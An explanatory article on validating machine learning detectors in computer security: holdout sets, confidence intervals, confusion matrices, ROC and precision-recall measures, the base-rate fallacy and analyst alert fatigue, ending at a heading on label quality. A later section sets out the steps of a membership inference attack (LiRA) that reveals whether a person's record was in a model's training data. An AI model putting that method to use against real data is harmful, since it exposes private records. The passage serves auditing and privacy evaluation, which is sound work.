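# Validating machine learning models against ground truth, and why accuracy can mislead in security

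## How is a machine learning model checked against ground truth?

To validate a machine learning model, a developer runs it on cases with recorded correct answers, called the ground truth, and counts how often the model's output matches them. In computer security, the model may be a malware detector, which labels program files as malicious or benign, or an intrusion detector, which does the same for network traffic. The model's accuracy is the share of its labels that match the ground truth. A detector can have very high accuracy and still serve its users badly, mostly because of the conditions under which it was tested.

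The term ground truth comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites. An analyst may identify a patch of pixels as a wheat field, but someone has to visit the field to confirm it. By 1972 NASA was using the term for data about materials on the earth's surface, used to calibrate measurements from above. The phrase itself is older, and the Oxford English Dictionary cites an 1833 poem by Henry Ellison in which it means a fundamental truth. Machine learning researchers later adopted the term and use it less literally, for the labels that count as correct when someone scores a model, however those labels were produced. The ground truth for a spam filter, for example, is whatever people marked as spam, rightly or wrongly.

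### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning malware detectors are usually built with supervised classification. A developer collects examples, labels each one, and runs a learning algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels. Many detectors give the model a list of numbers, called the file's features, instead of the file itself. These features record such things as the file's size, the text strings inside it and the fields of its header.

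In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a large public dataset this way. They gathered more than 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that scans each upload with about 70 antivirus products. They labeled a file "malicious" if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and "benign" if none did on a rescan at least 30 days after its first appearance. They discarded the files in between. The ground truth here is a vote among antivirus products rather than direct observation.

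A good fit to the training labels is weak evidence that a model will work on new data. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* gives the extreme case of a model that memorizes every training example and looks up the label when the example reappears. This model is perfectly accurate on the training data but can only guess on anything new. Developers therefore divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, then use the validation set to choose between versions that differ in their features, number of training rounds, or learning algorithm. They use the held-out test set only to measure the finished model.

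Joyce and colleagues trained on the 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks of their collection and tested on the 606,000 files from the last 12 weeks. Half of each set was malicious. Their main detector adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and they copied its settings from the model that came with an earlier dataset instead of tuning it. For another model, which identifies a piece of malware's family, they set aside 10% of each family's training files as a validation set and allowed training to stop early.

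The share of data to hold out for testing is a compromise. Too little training data makes the model under test weaker than the final one will be, so its score is too low, while too little test data makes the score noisy. The mlr3book, a manual for a machine learning package, gives two thirds for training and one third for testing as a rule of thumb. Joyce and colleagues had millions of files, so they could use a smaller share for testing, about 19%.

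The easiest rule for developers to break is that the test set must stay untouched until the end. Each time they check the test score and then change the model, a little information from the test set passes into the next version. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large this effect can be, using simulated data that contain nothing to learn. There were 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label from a coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst took what looked like a precaution and kept only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and passed a minimum size in both sets. She then combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, despite a true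 accuracy of 50%, because the held-out cases had helped to pick the attributes and could no longer give independent evidence about them.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If the held-out result is close to the training result, the algorithm confirms only that the two are close. Otherwise, it releases the held-out result with noise added.

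In practice, reusing test sets has done less damage than this experiment suggests. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers published theirs online. Yet *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new versions of three heavily used image test sets, they found little or no overfitting of this sort. This is reassuring for large public image collections, but *Generalization in Classification* still advises more vigilance where the test set is small and the stakes are high, as is true of many security problems.

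### The assumption that turns a score into a forecast

A test score measures a model's performance on past cases. Using it to predict performance on later cases requires assuming that both sets of cases come independently from the same probability distribution. Textbooks call this the IID assumption, for "independent and identically distributed", and the chapter *Generalization* states it for both training and test data. For a malware detector, "identically distributed" would mean that next month's files contain the same proportion of malware as the test set, from the same families and hidden by the same techniques. "Independent" would mean that no file's presence in the sample makes another's more likely.

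The mathematics is short. Let A be the model's expected accuracy, the probability that its output matches the label for a case taken at random from that distribution. Nobody can observe A. What the developer can observe is a, the share of n test cases on which output and label match. Under the assumption, every test case is like the toss of a coin that comes up "correct" with probability A. The average of n such tosses centres on A, and its standard deviation is √(A(1 − A)/n). Putting the measured a in place of the unknown A gives the standard error of the test score:

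standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

Suppose a detector's output matches the label on 940 of 1,000 test files. Its measured accuracy is a = 0.94, with a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06/1,000), or about 0.0075. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of a, from about 92.5% to 95.5%. Another detector that scores 95% on a test of the same size may therefore be no better.

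Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many cases. *Generalization in Classification* calculates that, when nothing is known about A in advance, a margin of one percentage point requires about 2,500 cases if the margin is one standard deviation, 10,000 if it is two, and about 15,000 for a guarantee that holds for finite samples without a large-n approximation.

The formula for the confidence interval relies on an approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT) that fails on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 cases per test, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The failure is most obvious at extreme scores. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no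 uncertainty about the model's true accuracy. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

The formula also counts every case as a separate piece of evidence. If cases come in clusters, such as several exam questions about one passage, n overstates how much evidence the tester has. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), standard errors that allow for clusters were more than three times as large as the naive ones on the same data. Malware also comes in clusters because one family can produce thousands of nearly identical files. Joyce and colleagues discarded near-duplicates within each week of collection, which helps, but 12 families still account for about a third of the malicious files in their training and test sets.

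These corrections don't address the other half of the assumption, that test data and future data come from the same distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) noted that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning relies on this, and they tested it directly. They rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same sources and labelling procedure, then ran a decade's worth of published models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The model that had led on ImageNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and chance could account for only about one point of the drop.

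Overuse of the old test sets does not seem to explain the lower scores on the new images. The models kept almost exactly the same order, and the later ones, whose developers had had the most time to adapt to the old images, lost less than the early ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the scores returned almost exactly to their old levels. So a difference in selection too subtle for careful people to notice moved the score by ten times its sampling error, even though no attacker had tampered with the data. The stable ranking is enough for a researcher comparing designs, but someone who has to staff an alarm desk needs the absolute score.

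### The confusion matrix

Accuracy lumps two kinds of mistake together, and in security they have very different costs. A confusion matrix separates them. Take again the 1,000 test files, with 940 correct verdicts, and suppose that 200 of the files are malicious and 800 benign:

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: malicious | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
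| Label: benign | 40 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 800 |

All the common measures are ratios of these numbers.

- Accuracy is the share of all files with a correct verdict: (180 + 760)/1,000 = 94%.
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious files that the model flags: 180/200 = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags: 40/800 = 5%.
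- Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious: 180/(180 + 40) = 82%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which here comes to 86%. It is high only when both are high, and it ignores the true negatives.

A detector that labels every file benign would score 80% accuracy on this test with a recall of zero, and its accuracy would be even higher if malware were rarer. Recall and the false positive rate each use counts from only one row of the table, so changing the mix of malicious and benign files does not in itself alter them. Precision uses counts from both rows and depends heavily on the mix.

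The measures also differ in how uncertain they are. The 94% accuracy is calculated from all 1,000 files, but the 90% recall is calculated from only the 200 malicious ones. The standard error of the recall is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. Even a large test set can provide very little evidence about the cases that matter most if it contains few of them.

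### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors do not output a bare verdict. They output a score, say between 0 and 1, and a person chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The confusion matrix above belongs to a single threshold. If that threshold was 0.5, then for the same 1,000 files a stricter and a looser one might give these results:

| Threshold | Malicious flagged (of 200) | Benign flagged (of 800) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
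|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 140 | 8 | 70% | 1% | 95% | 93.2% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 40 | 90% | 5% | 82% | 94.0% |
| 0.2 | 194 | 160 | 97% | 20% | 55% | 83.4% |

The model is the same in every row. Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.5, but that isn't a reason to use that threshold. An office with one analyst to read the alarms may prefer 8 false alarms to 40, even though the detector will miss more. A team cleaning up after a break-in may prefer the bottom row.

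Recall or the false positive rate at one threshold therefore describes a detector only partly. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. When the threshold is above every score, nothing raises an alarm, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs through the points in the table, (1%, 70%), (5%, 90%) and (20%, 97%), and ends at the top right corner, where everything raises an alarm. Random scores would give a straight diagonal between these corners. *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* calls the curve a "simple yet complete empirical description" of the effects of choosing different thresholds.

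The area under this curve, ROC-AUC, summarizes it in one number. In the example, the area under straight lines joining the three points and the two corners is about 0.96. ROC-AUC is also the probability that a random malicious case gets a higher score than a random benign one. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, write it as an average over all such pairs, in which a pair counts 1 if the malicious case scores higher, ½ if the two scores tie, and 0 otherwise. For example, if two malicious files score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The malicious file at 0.9 scores higher than all three benign files, which adds 3. The malicious file at 0.4 scores lower than one, ties with one and scores higher than one, which adds 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6, a ROC-AUC of 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect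 ranking gives 1.

ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, regardless of where the threshold is set. It gives weight to the whole curve, including false positive rates of 30% or 50%, which no one would accept in a malware scanner. Joyce and colleagues report the EMBER2024 detector's ROC-AUC as 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another, both close to a perfect score of 1. But at the threshold where 1% of benign files raise a false alarm, its recall is 94.48%, so it misses about one malicious file in 18. They add that many malware detection tasks need false positive rates below 0.1%.

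### Cross-validation

When labelled data are scarce, it is hard to give up a third of them for testing. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing, though never at the same time. In K-fold cross-validation, the developer shuffles the data and divides them into K equal parts, called folds. With ten folds, a common choice, the learning algorithm trains on nine and the developer tests the resulting model on the tenth, repeating this until each fold has been the test set once. The performance estimate is the average over all the held-out cases. O'Connell and Speiser proved that this method gives a less noisy estimate than repeatedly drawing random splits, because every case counts equally in training and in testing. To a first approximation, the number of folds does not affect the noise.

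The procedure trains ten models and averages their errors, but the model put into use is usually an eleventh, fitted to all the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that the estimate tracks the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same kind more closely than it tracks the error of the model fitted to the dataset in hand. They also found that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Each case is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated, and the standard formula ignores this. In one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

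Cross-validation does not solve the problem of a reused test set either. Dwork and colleagues point out that the analyst in their example would have misled herself in the same way with cross-validation, because she would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and evaluate the final classifier. The usual practice is to cross-validate within the training data, instead of using a separate validation set, and still hold out a test set.

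### What the procedure takes for granted

The arithmetic above holds only if the test resembles the conditions in which the model will be used. In security, four conditions are in doubt: that malicious cases appear in the test at a realistic base rate, meaning their share of everything the model will process in use; that the labels are correct; that the test measures the property the defender cares about; and that the data come from a stable source that nobody is manipulating to defeat the model.

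## Why can a detector with high accuracy raise mostly false alarms?

Attacks make up a tiny share of what most security tools examine, so a low error rate on benign cases can still produce far more false alarms than there are attacks to find. Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of all cases, a share r × b are attacks that raise an alarm, and a share f × (1 − b) are benign cases that raise one. Precision is the share of true alarms divided by the share of all alarms:

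precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

A detector with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% has 99% accuracy and 99% precision on a balanced test, where half the cases are malicious. On a network where 100 of every million events are attacks, the same detector flags 99 of the 100 attacks, but also 1% of the 999,900 benign events, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Its accuracy is still 99%, but its precision falls below 1%.

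| Base rate | True alarms per million events | False alarms per million events | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

True alarms outnumber false ones only if the false positive rate f is less than r × b/(1 − b), where r is the share of attacks detected and b is the base rate. For rare attacks, this limit is close to r × b. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false positive rate must be below about 1 in 10,000 for most alarms to be real. At the threshold where the EMBER2024 detector wrongly flags 1% of benign files, fewer than one in ten flagged files would be malware if one file in 1,000 were malicious.

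A model that never raises an alarm would correctly classify 999,900 of the million events above. Its 99.99% accuracy beats the working detector's 99%, a result known as the accuracy paradox. Researchers have long known about it, but many still report accuracy. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, cite a review in which 201 of 517 papers on data with a rare class used accuracy as a measure. They also came across several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always predicting the common class. Precision on the test set can mislead too, because researchers often keep all their malicious samples and discard most of the benign ones. To correct for this, researchers can measure recall and the false positive rate on the test set, then put a realistic base rate into the formula.

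### Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked through this problem for a small imaginary computer site. He developed the argument a year later in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a positive test result without asking how rare the condition is.

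Axelsson's site has a few dozen workstations and users, and its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging something a user or program did. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated that each would affect ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. Intrusions would therefore affect 20 of the million daily records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

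With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives

precision = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 66%

so a third of the alarms are false even for this extremely good detector. (The 1999 version misprints the result as 0.66%.) Lowering the recall to a more realistic 70% only brings precision down to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 brings it down to about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the limit on an intrusion detector's usefulness was its ability to suppress false alarms.

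He assumed that a single security officer, who also had other duties, would read the alarms. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he turned to research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Most of the published detectors he reviewed did much worse than that. Several had false positive rates between ten and 1,000 times his target of 1 in 100,000, even though he used the most favourable figure wherever a study gave a range. Three came close, including the best entrant in a large trial for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

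The rarity of attacks also makes the absence of an alarm look more informative than it is. On Axelsson's site, 99.998% of records are benign, so even if a detector never raised an alarm, 99.998% of the records it passed would be harmless.

The weakest part of the calculation is the unit of counting, an issue Axelsson admitted he had "somewhat skirted". He grouped ten records into one "event", which gave him 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Counting single records instead would leave the base rate and precision unchanged, but at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would increase the number of false alarms to review from about 100 a day to about 1,000.

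The unit a detector judges can also change what its precision means for the analyst. Suppose a detector with perfect recall judges single records, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It flags the 20 intrusive records and about ten benign ones, so its precision is about two-thirds. But the 20 true alarms come from only two intrusions. If the ten false alarms are unrelated to each other, the analyst has 12 separate incidents to investigate, and only two of them, or 17%, are real.

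Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise with network packets as the unit. He assumed 2.5 terabytes of inbound traffic a day, a figure from 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of packets raise a false alarm, close to the best rate he found in published work, there are about 442,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, checking them would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is a good argument against judging packets one at a time, but it doesn't carry over to detectors that judge whole connections. Connections are far fewer than packets, and Erbacher accepts that these detectors have less of a problem. Estimating workload from a false positive rate also requires knowing the unit and the number of units per day.

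The term "false alarm rate" can also cause confusion because papers define it differently. Erbacher found some that define it as the share of benign cases flagged, others that define it as the share of alarms that are false, and others that use the formula for missed attacks. In the example at the start of this section, 1% of benign cases are flagged, but 99% of alarms are false.

### What analysts see

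Many organizations have a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and investigates alarms. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied one at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitoring tool produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. From 2020, a router automatically blocked the addresses involved in some alerts, so the staff did not have to read them all.

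The tool's precision depends on which alerts count as correct. The 0.01% figure leaves out alerts from real attacks that failed, which made up at least 27% of the total. It also leaves out the 49% that were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected what its rule described but the activity had a legitimate reason. A team that wants to know about failed attacks would put the precision at 27% or more. Despite the large number of alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not have been found from the network alerts.

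Analysts in other centers describe a similar load. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". This is a share of alarms, so it implies a precision of 1% but does not give the false positive rate. It is also one person's estimate. One survey respondent put the real threats at one in every 100 alerts investigated, while another reported 50 in 200.

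The interviewers asked what a false positive was and found that most were benign triggers. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database, so each sale set off the alarm for a database attack. Alahmadi and colleagues think the distinction between false positives and benign triggers helps explain why SOC staff in a 2019 interview study did not regard false positives as a major problem. A better classifier may do little about benign triggers if the data it receives doesn't show why the activity is harmless.

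An organization also cannot assume that analysts will sort true alarms from false ones without error. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts in a European SOC six cases built from its own alarms. The analysts judged correctly whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. These percentages are rough because they come from 12 people at one center. Still, the analysts were professionals using their usual tools, and a queue of thousands of alarms would leave much less time for each case.

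In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Ndichu, Ban and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI systems that filter, rank or group alarms. They regard Axelsson's constraint as a main cause of alert fatigue more than two decades after he described it, and note that few of the systems have been tested in a working SOC. Overloaded analysts cope by suppressing whole types of alert or reading only those rated high severity, and attackers can exploit the resulting gaps.

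Ranking the alarms can help without changing the detector that raised them. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) scored each alert by simple signs of risk, such as how many different rules had fired on the same machine within an hour. Their hardest dataset, from a test network, contained 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. An analyst who read only the top tenth of the ranked list would see 43 of the 44 true alerts, compared with about 29 if the list were ranked by the tool's own severity level. But the top tenth still contains about 919 alerts, so its precision is less than 5%.

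### Choosing another measure

Researchers who give up accuracy have several replacements to choose from, and these can disagree about which detector is better. Suppose two detectors give only a verdict, alarm or no alarm. The "sensitive" one has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The "quiet" one has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Here are their scores on a balanced test and on a stream with 100 attacks per million events:

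| Measure | Sensitive, balanced | Quiet, balanced | Sensitive, 100 per million | Quiet, 100 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 75.0% | 99.0% | 99.985% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 99.98% | 0.9% | 33% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.945 | 0.75 | 0.945 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

For every million events in the stream, the sensitive detector finds 90 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, while the quiet one finds 50 and raises about 100. The quiet detector is more accurate on this stream, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate.

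ROC-AUC does not depend on the base rate. For a detector with a single threshold, the ROC curve consists of two straight lines, and the area under them is (1 + r − f)/2, where r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. With r unchanged, cutting f from 1% to 0.01% adds only about 0.005 to the area, although it removes 99% of the false alarms. Brabec and Machlica note that if a network defender can accept a false positive rate of at most 1 in 10,000, then 99.99% of the area under a ROC curve covers settings that nobody would use.

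That objection is weaker when the cases are alerts another tool has already raised, since analysts may be able to read a tenth of them or more. Uetz and colleagues chose ROC-AUC as their main measure because teams differ in how much of the list they can read, and the researchers did not want to favor the very top.

**The precision-recall curve** plots precision against recall at every threshold. When one class is rare, many researchers prefer to use the area under this curve, called PR-AUC or average precision. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, favors average precision over ROC-AUC in such cases because ROC-AUC does not account for precision. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also calls PR-AUC the preferred measure when classes are heavily imbalanced.

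McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this as a general rule. They showed that both areas can be written as averages over thresholds t, where t takes the scores that the model gives to malicious cases:

ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

Few cases score above t when the threshold is high, so the division gives a false positive there more weight. ROC-AUC weights all false positives equally. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes matter, whatever the base rate. PR-AUC suits a team that reads only the top of a ranked list. It is a poor guide where a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, because the important mistakes are then malicious cases with low scores. McDermott and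 colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, fixing the mistake that raises PR-AUC most will help a group in which positive cases are common instead of one in which they are rare. A security company that chose its model by PR-AUC might therefore serve customers who are attacked often better than the others.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that PR-AUC also changes with the base rate. The same ROC curve can correspond to a good precision-recall curve when the ratio of positives to negatives is 1 to 10 and a much worse one when it is 1 to 100. Two teams whose VirusTotal samples have different base rates therefore cannot compare their PR-AUCs directly. The ranking of two classifiers can also reverse as the base rate changes, so a researcher could pick a ratio at which a favored method wins. Brabec and colleagues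 recommend plotting the score over a range of base rates.

**F1** has the same weakness. The table shows that the sensitive detector scores highest on the balanced test but falls far behind on the stream. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which few security teams would do.

**The Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC) is the correlation between verdict and label. It uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, with TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones:

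MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1 means perfect agreement between predictions and labels, and 0 means no correlation. A model earns no credit for always predicting the common class, so some researchers recommend MCC for rare classes. But MCC still depends on the base rate, and the sensitive detector's MCC falls from 0.89 to 0.09 between the two settings. Uetz and colleagues left out F1 and MCC because each describes performance at only one threshold, and every SOC has its own.

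**Recall at a fixed low false positive rate** is the share of attacks a detector catches when it may flag only, say, 1 in 10,000 benign cases. The quiet detector catches 50%. The sensitive one could reach that rate by discarding 99 of every 100 alarms at random, but its recall would fall to 0.9%. The measure does not change with the base rate, and it compares detectors only at settings a defender could use. However, someone has to choose the rate, and the detector with the higher recall at 1 in 10,000 may have the lower recall at 1 in 1,000.

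**Expected cost** is closest to the decision that a defender actually faces. If a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs F, the average cost per event is

b × (1 − r) × M + (1 − b) × f × F

In the stream above, the sensitive detector misses 40 fewer attacks than the quiet one but raises about 9,900 more false alarms, so it is cheaper if a miss costs more than about 250 times as much as a false alarm. Erbacher puts the average cost of a successful attack at $3.92 million and assigns no value to a true negative. He rejects accuracy because it gives detected attacks and true negatives equal weight. If a miss cost $3.92 million and a false alarm cost a few minutes' pay, the sensitive detector would be far cheaper.

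But the formula assumes that every alarm gets the same attention. At 12 alarms an hour, the team would need about 840 hours to read the sensitive detector's alarms and about 12 hours to read the quiet one's. If the team does not have 840 hours, some real attacks will sit unread among the false alarms, and the team will catch fewer than the 90% that the detector flags. M is also hard to estimate, since most attacks do not end in a multimillion-dollar breach.

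### How many benign cases a test needs

A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 is hard to demonstrate because errors at that rate seldom appear in a test. If the true rate is f, then n independent benign cases produce no false alarms with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% confidence bound, the tester sets this probability to 5% and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

To be 95% confident that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs to run it on about 300,000 benign cases without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, the tester needs about 474,000 cases. With no false alarms in 10,000 cases, the tester can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At Axelsson's base rate, a detector with perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 3 in 10,000 would have a precision of only 6%.

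The EMBER2024 test set has about 303,000 benign files, which is just enough to support the claim, but only if the detector makes no errors on them and the files are independent.

Estimating the false positive rate takes many more cases than setting an upper limit on it. With 300,000 benign cases and a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester should expect three false alarms, and the standard error is 58% of the rate. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100 false alarms, which requires about 10 million benign cases. Brabec and colleagues proved that the resulting uncertainty in precision is at most the larger of the relative uncertainties in recall and in the false positive rate.

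In 2018, Brabec and Machlica advised researchers to make the mix of attacks and benign cases in a test set as close to the real one as they could. Two years later, with two more coauthors, they argued that matching it is often a mistake. Suppose a tester has 100,000 benign cases and keeps only ten attacks to reproduce a ratio of 1 in 10,000. A measured recall of 90% would then have a standard error of more than nine percentage points. Provided that the extra attacks come from the population the detector will be used on, it is better to keep them all, measure recall and the false positive rate as exactly as possible, and then calculate precision for the real base rate.

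### Membership inference, where the average hides the victims

Accuracy can mislead even when the two classes are equally common, if the harm falls on a few people. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to tell whether a particular record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Developers also run these attacks on their own models to check how much the models leak, and they have exact ground truth because they know which records went into training.

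Researchers commonly scored membership inference attacks by their accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members, where guessing gives 50%. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue against this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is practically useless. ROC-AUC is no better a measure, since the first attack scores only about 0.51.

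They then tested a simple real attack on an image classifier. They trained the classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10 and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits the correct label, and training lowers it, so the attack guesses that images with low loss were in the training data. Its accuracy was about 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. It correctly identified all of the 1% with the highest loss as non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

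The attack fails because some images are easy to classify whether or not the model has seen them. Carlini and colleagues therefore built the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which works out what to expect for each record separately:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" similar to the target, half of them with the record in their training data and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
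3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model and divides the height of the "with" curve at the observed value by the height of the "without" curve. A high ratio points to membership.

With 256 shadow models, LiRA found 8.4% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a harder set of images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, only about four percentage points above the simple attack's. Among older attacks, the two measures gave nearly opposite rankings:

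| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss attack (Yeom et al.) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Attack aimed at outliers (Long et al.) | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at very low false positive rates, along with the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale. They prefer this to precision because the share of members among the records an attacker might try is often unknown, though it still affects how much the attacker learns. On a balanced set, LiRA's 8.4% recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% means that nearly 99% of the records it flags as members are members. If only one candidate record in 1,000 were a member, about 8% of the flagged records would be members.

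They also report a recall of 2.2% on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.001%, but this figure has the same sample-size problem. With 25,000 non-members and ten repetitions of the attack, that rate amounts to two or three false positives. A rate of 0.1% amounts to about 250, so the 8.4% recall at that rate is much more reliable.

Later work has largely adopted both the measure and the attack. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) builds on LiRA and reports that setting the threshold separately for each record greatly improves membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes recall at a low false positive rate as the usual measure, but adds that the standard way of estimating it often requires training too many models to be practical. Training hundreds of copies is feasible for a CIFAR-10 model, which takes about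 six minutes to train, but not for a large language model. The same paper warns that LiRA may be weaker than the best possible attack if the losses do not follow a bell curve. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still treats LiRA as the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models. If an auditor could train only a few shadow models, a weak attack result is therefore poor evidence that the model being tested keeps its training data private.

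## How far can the labels themselves be trusted?

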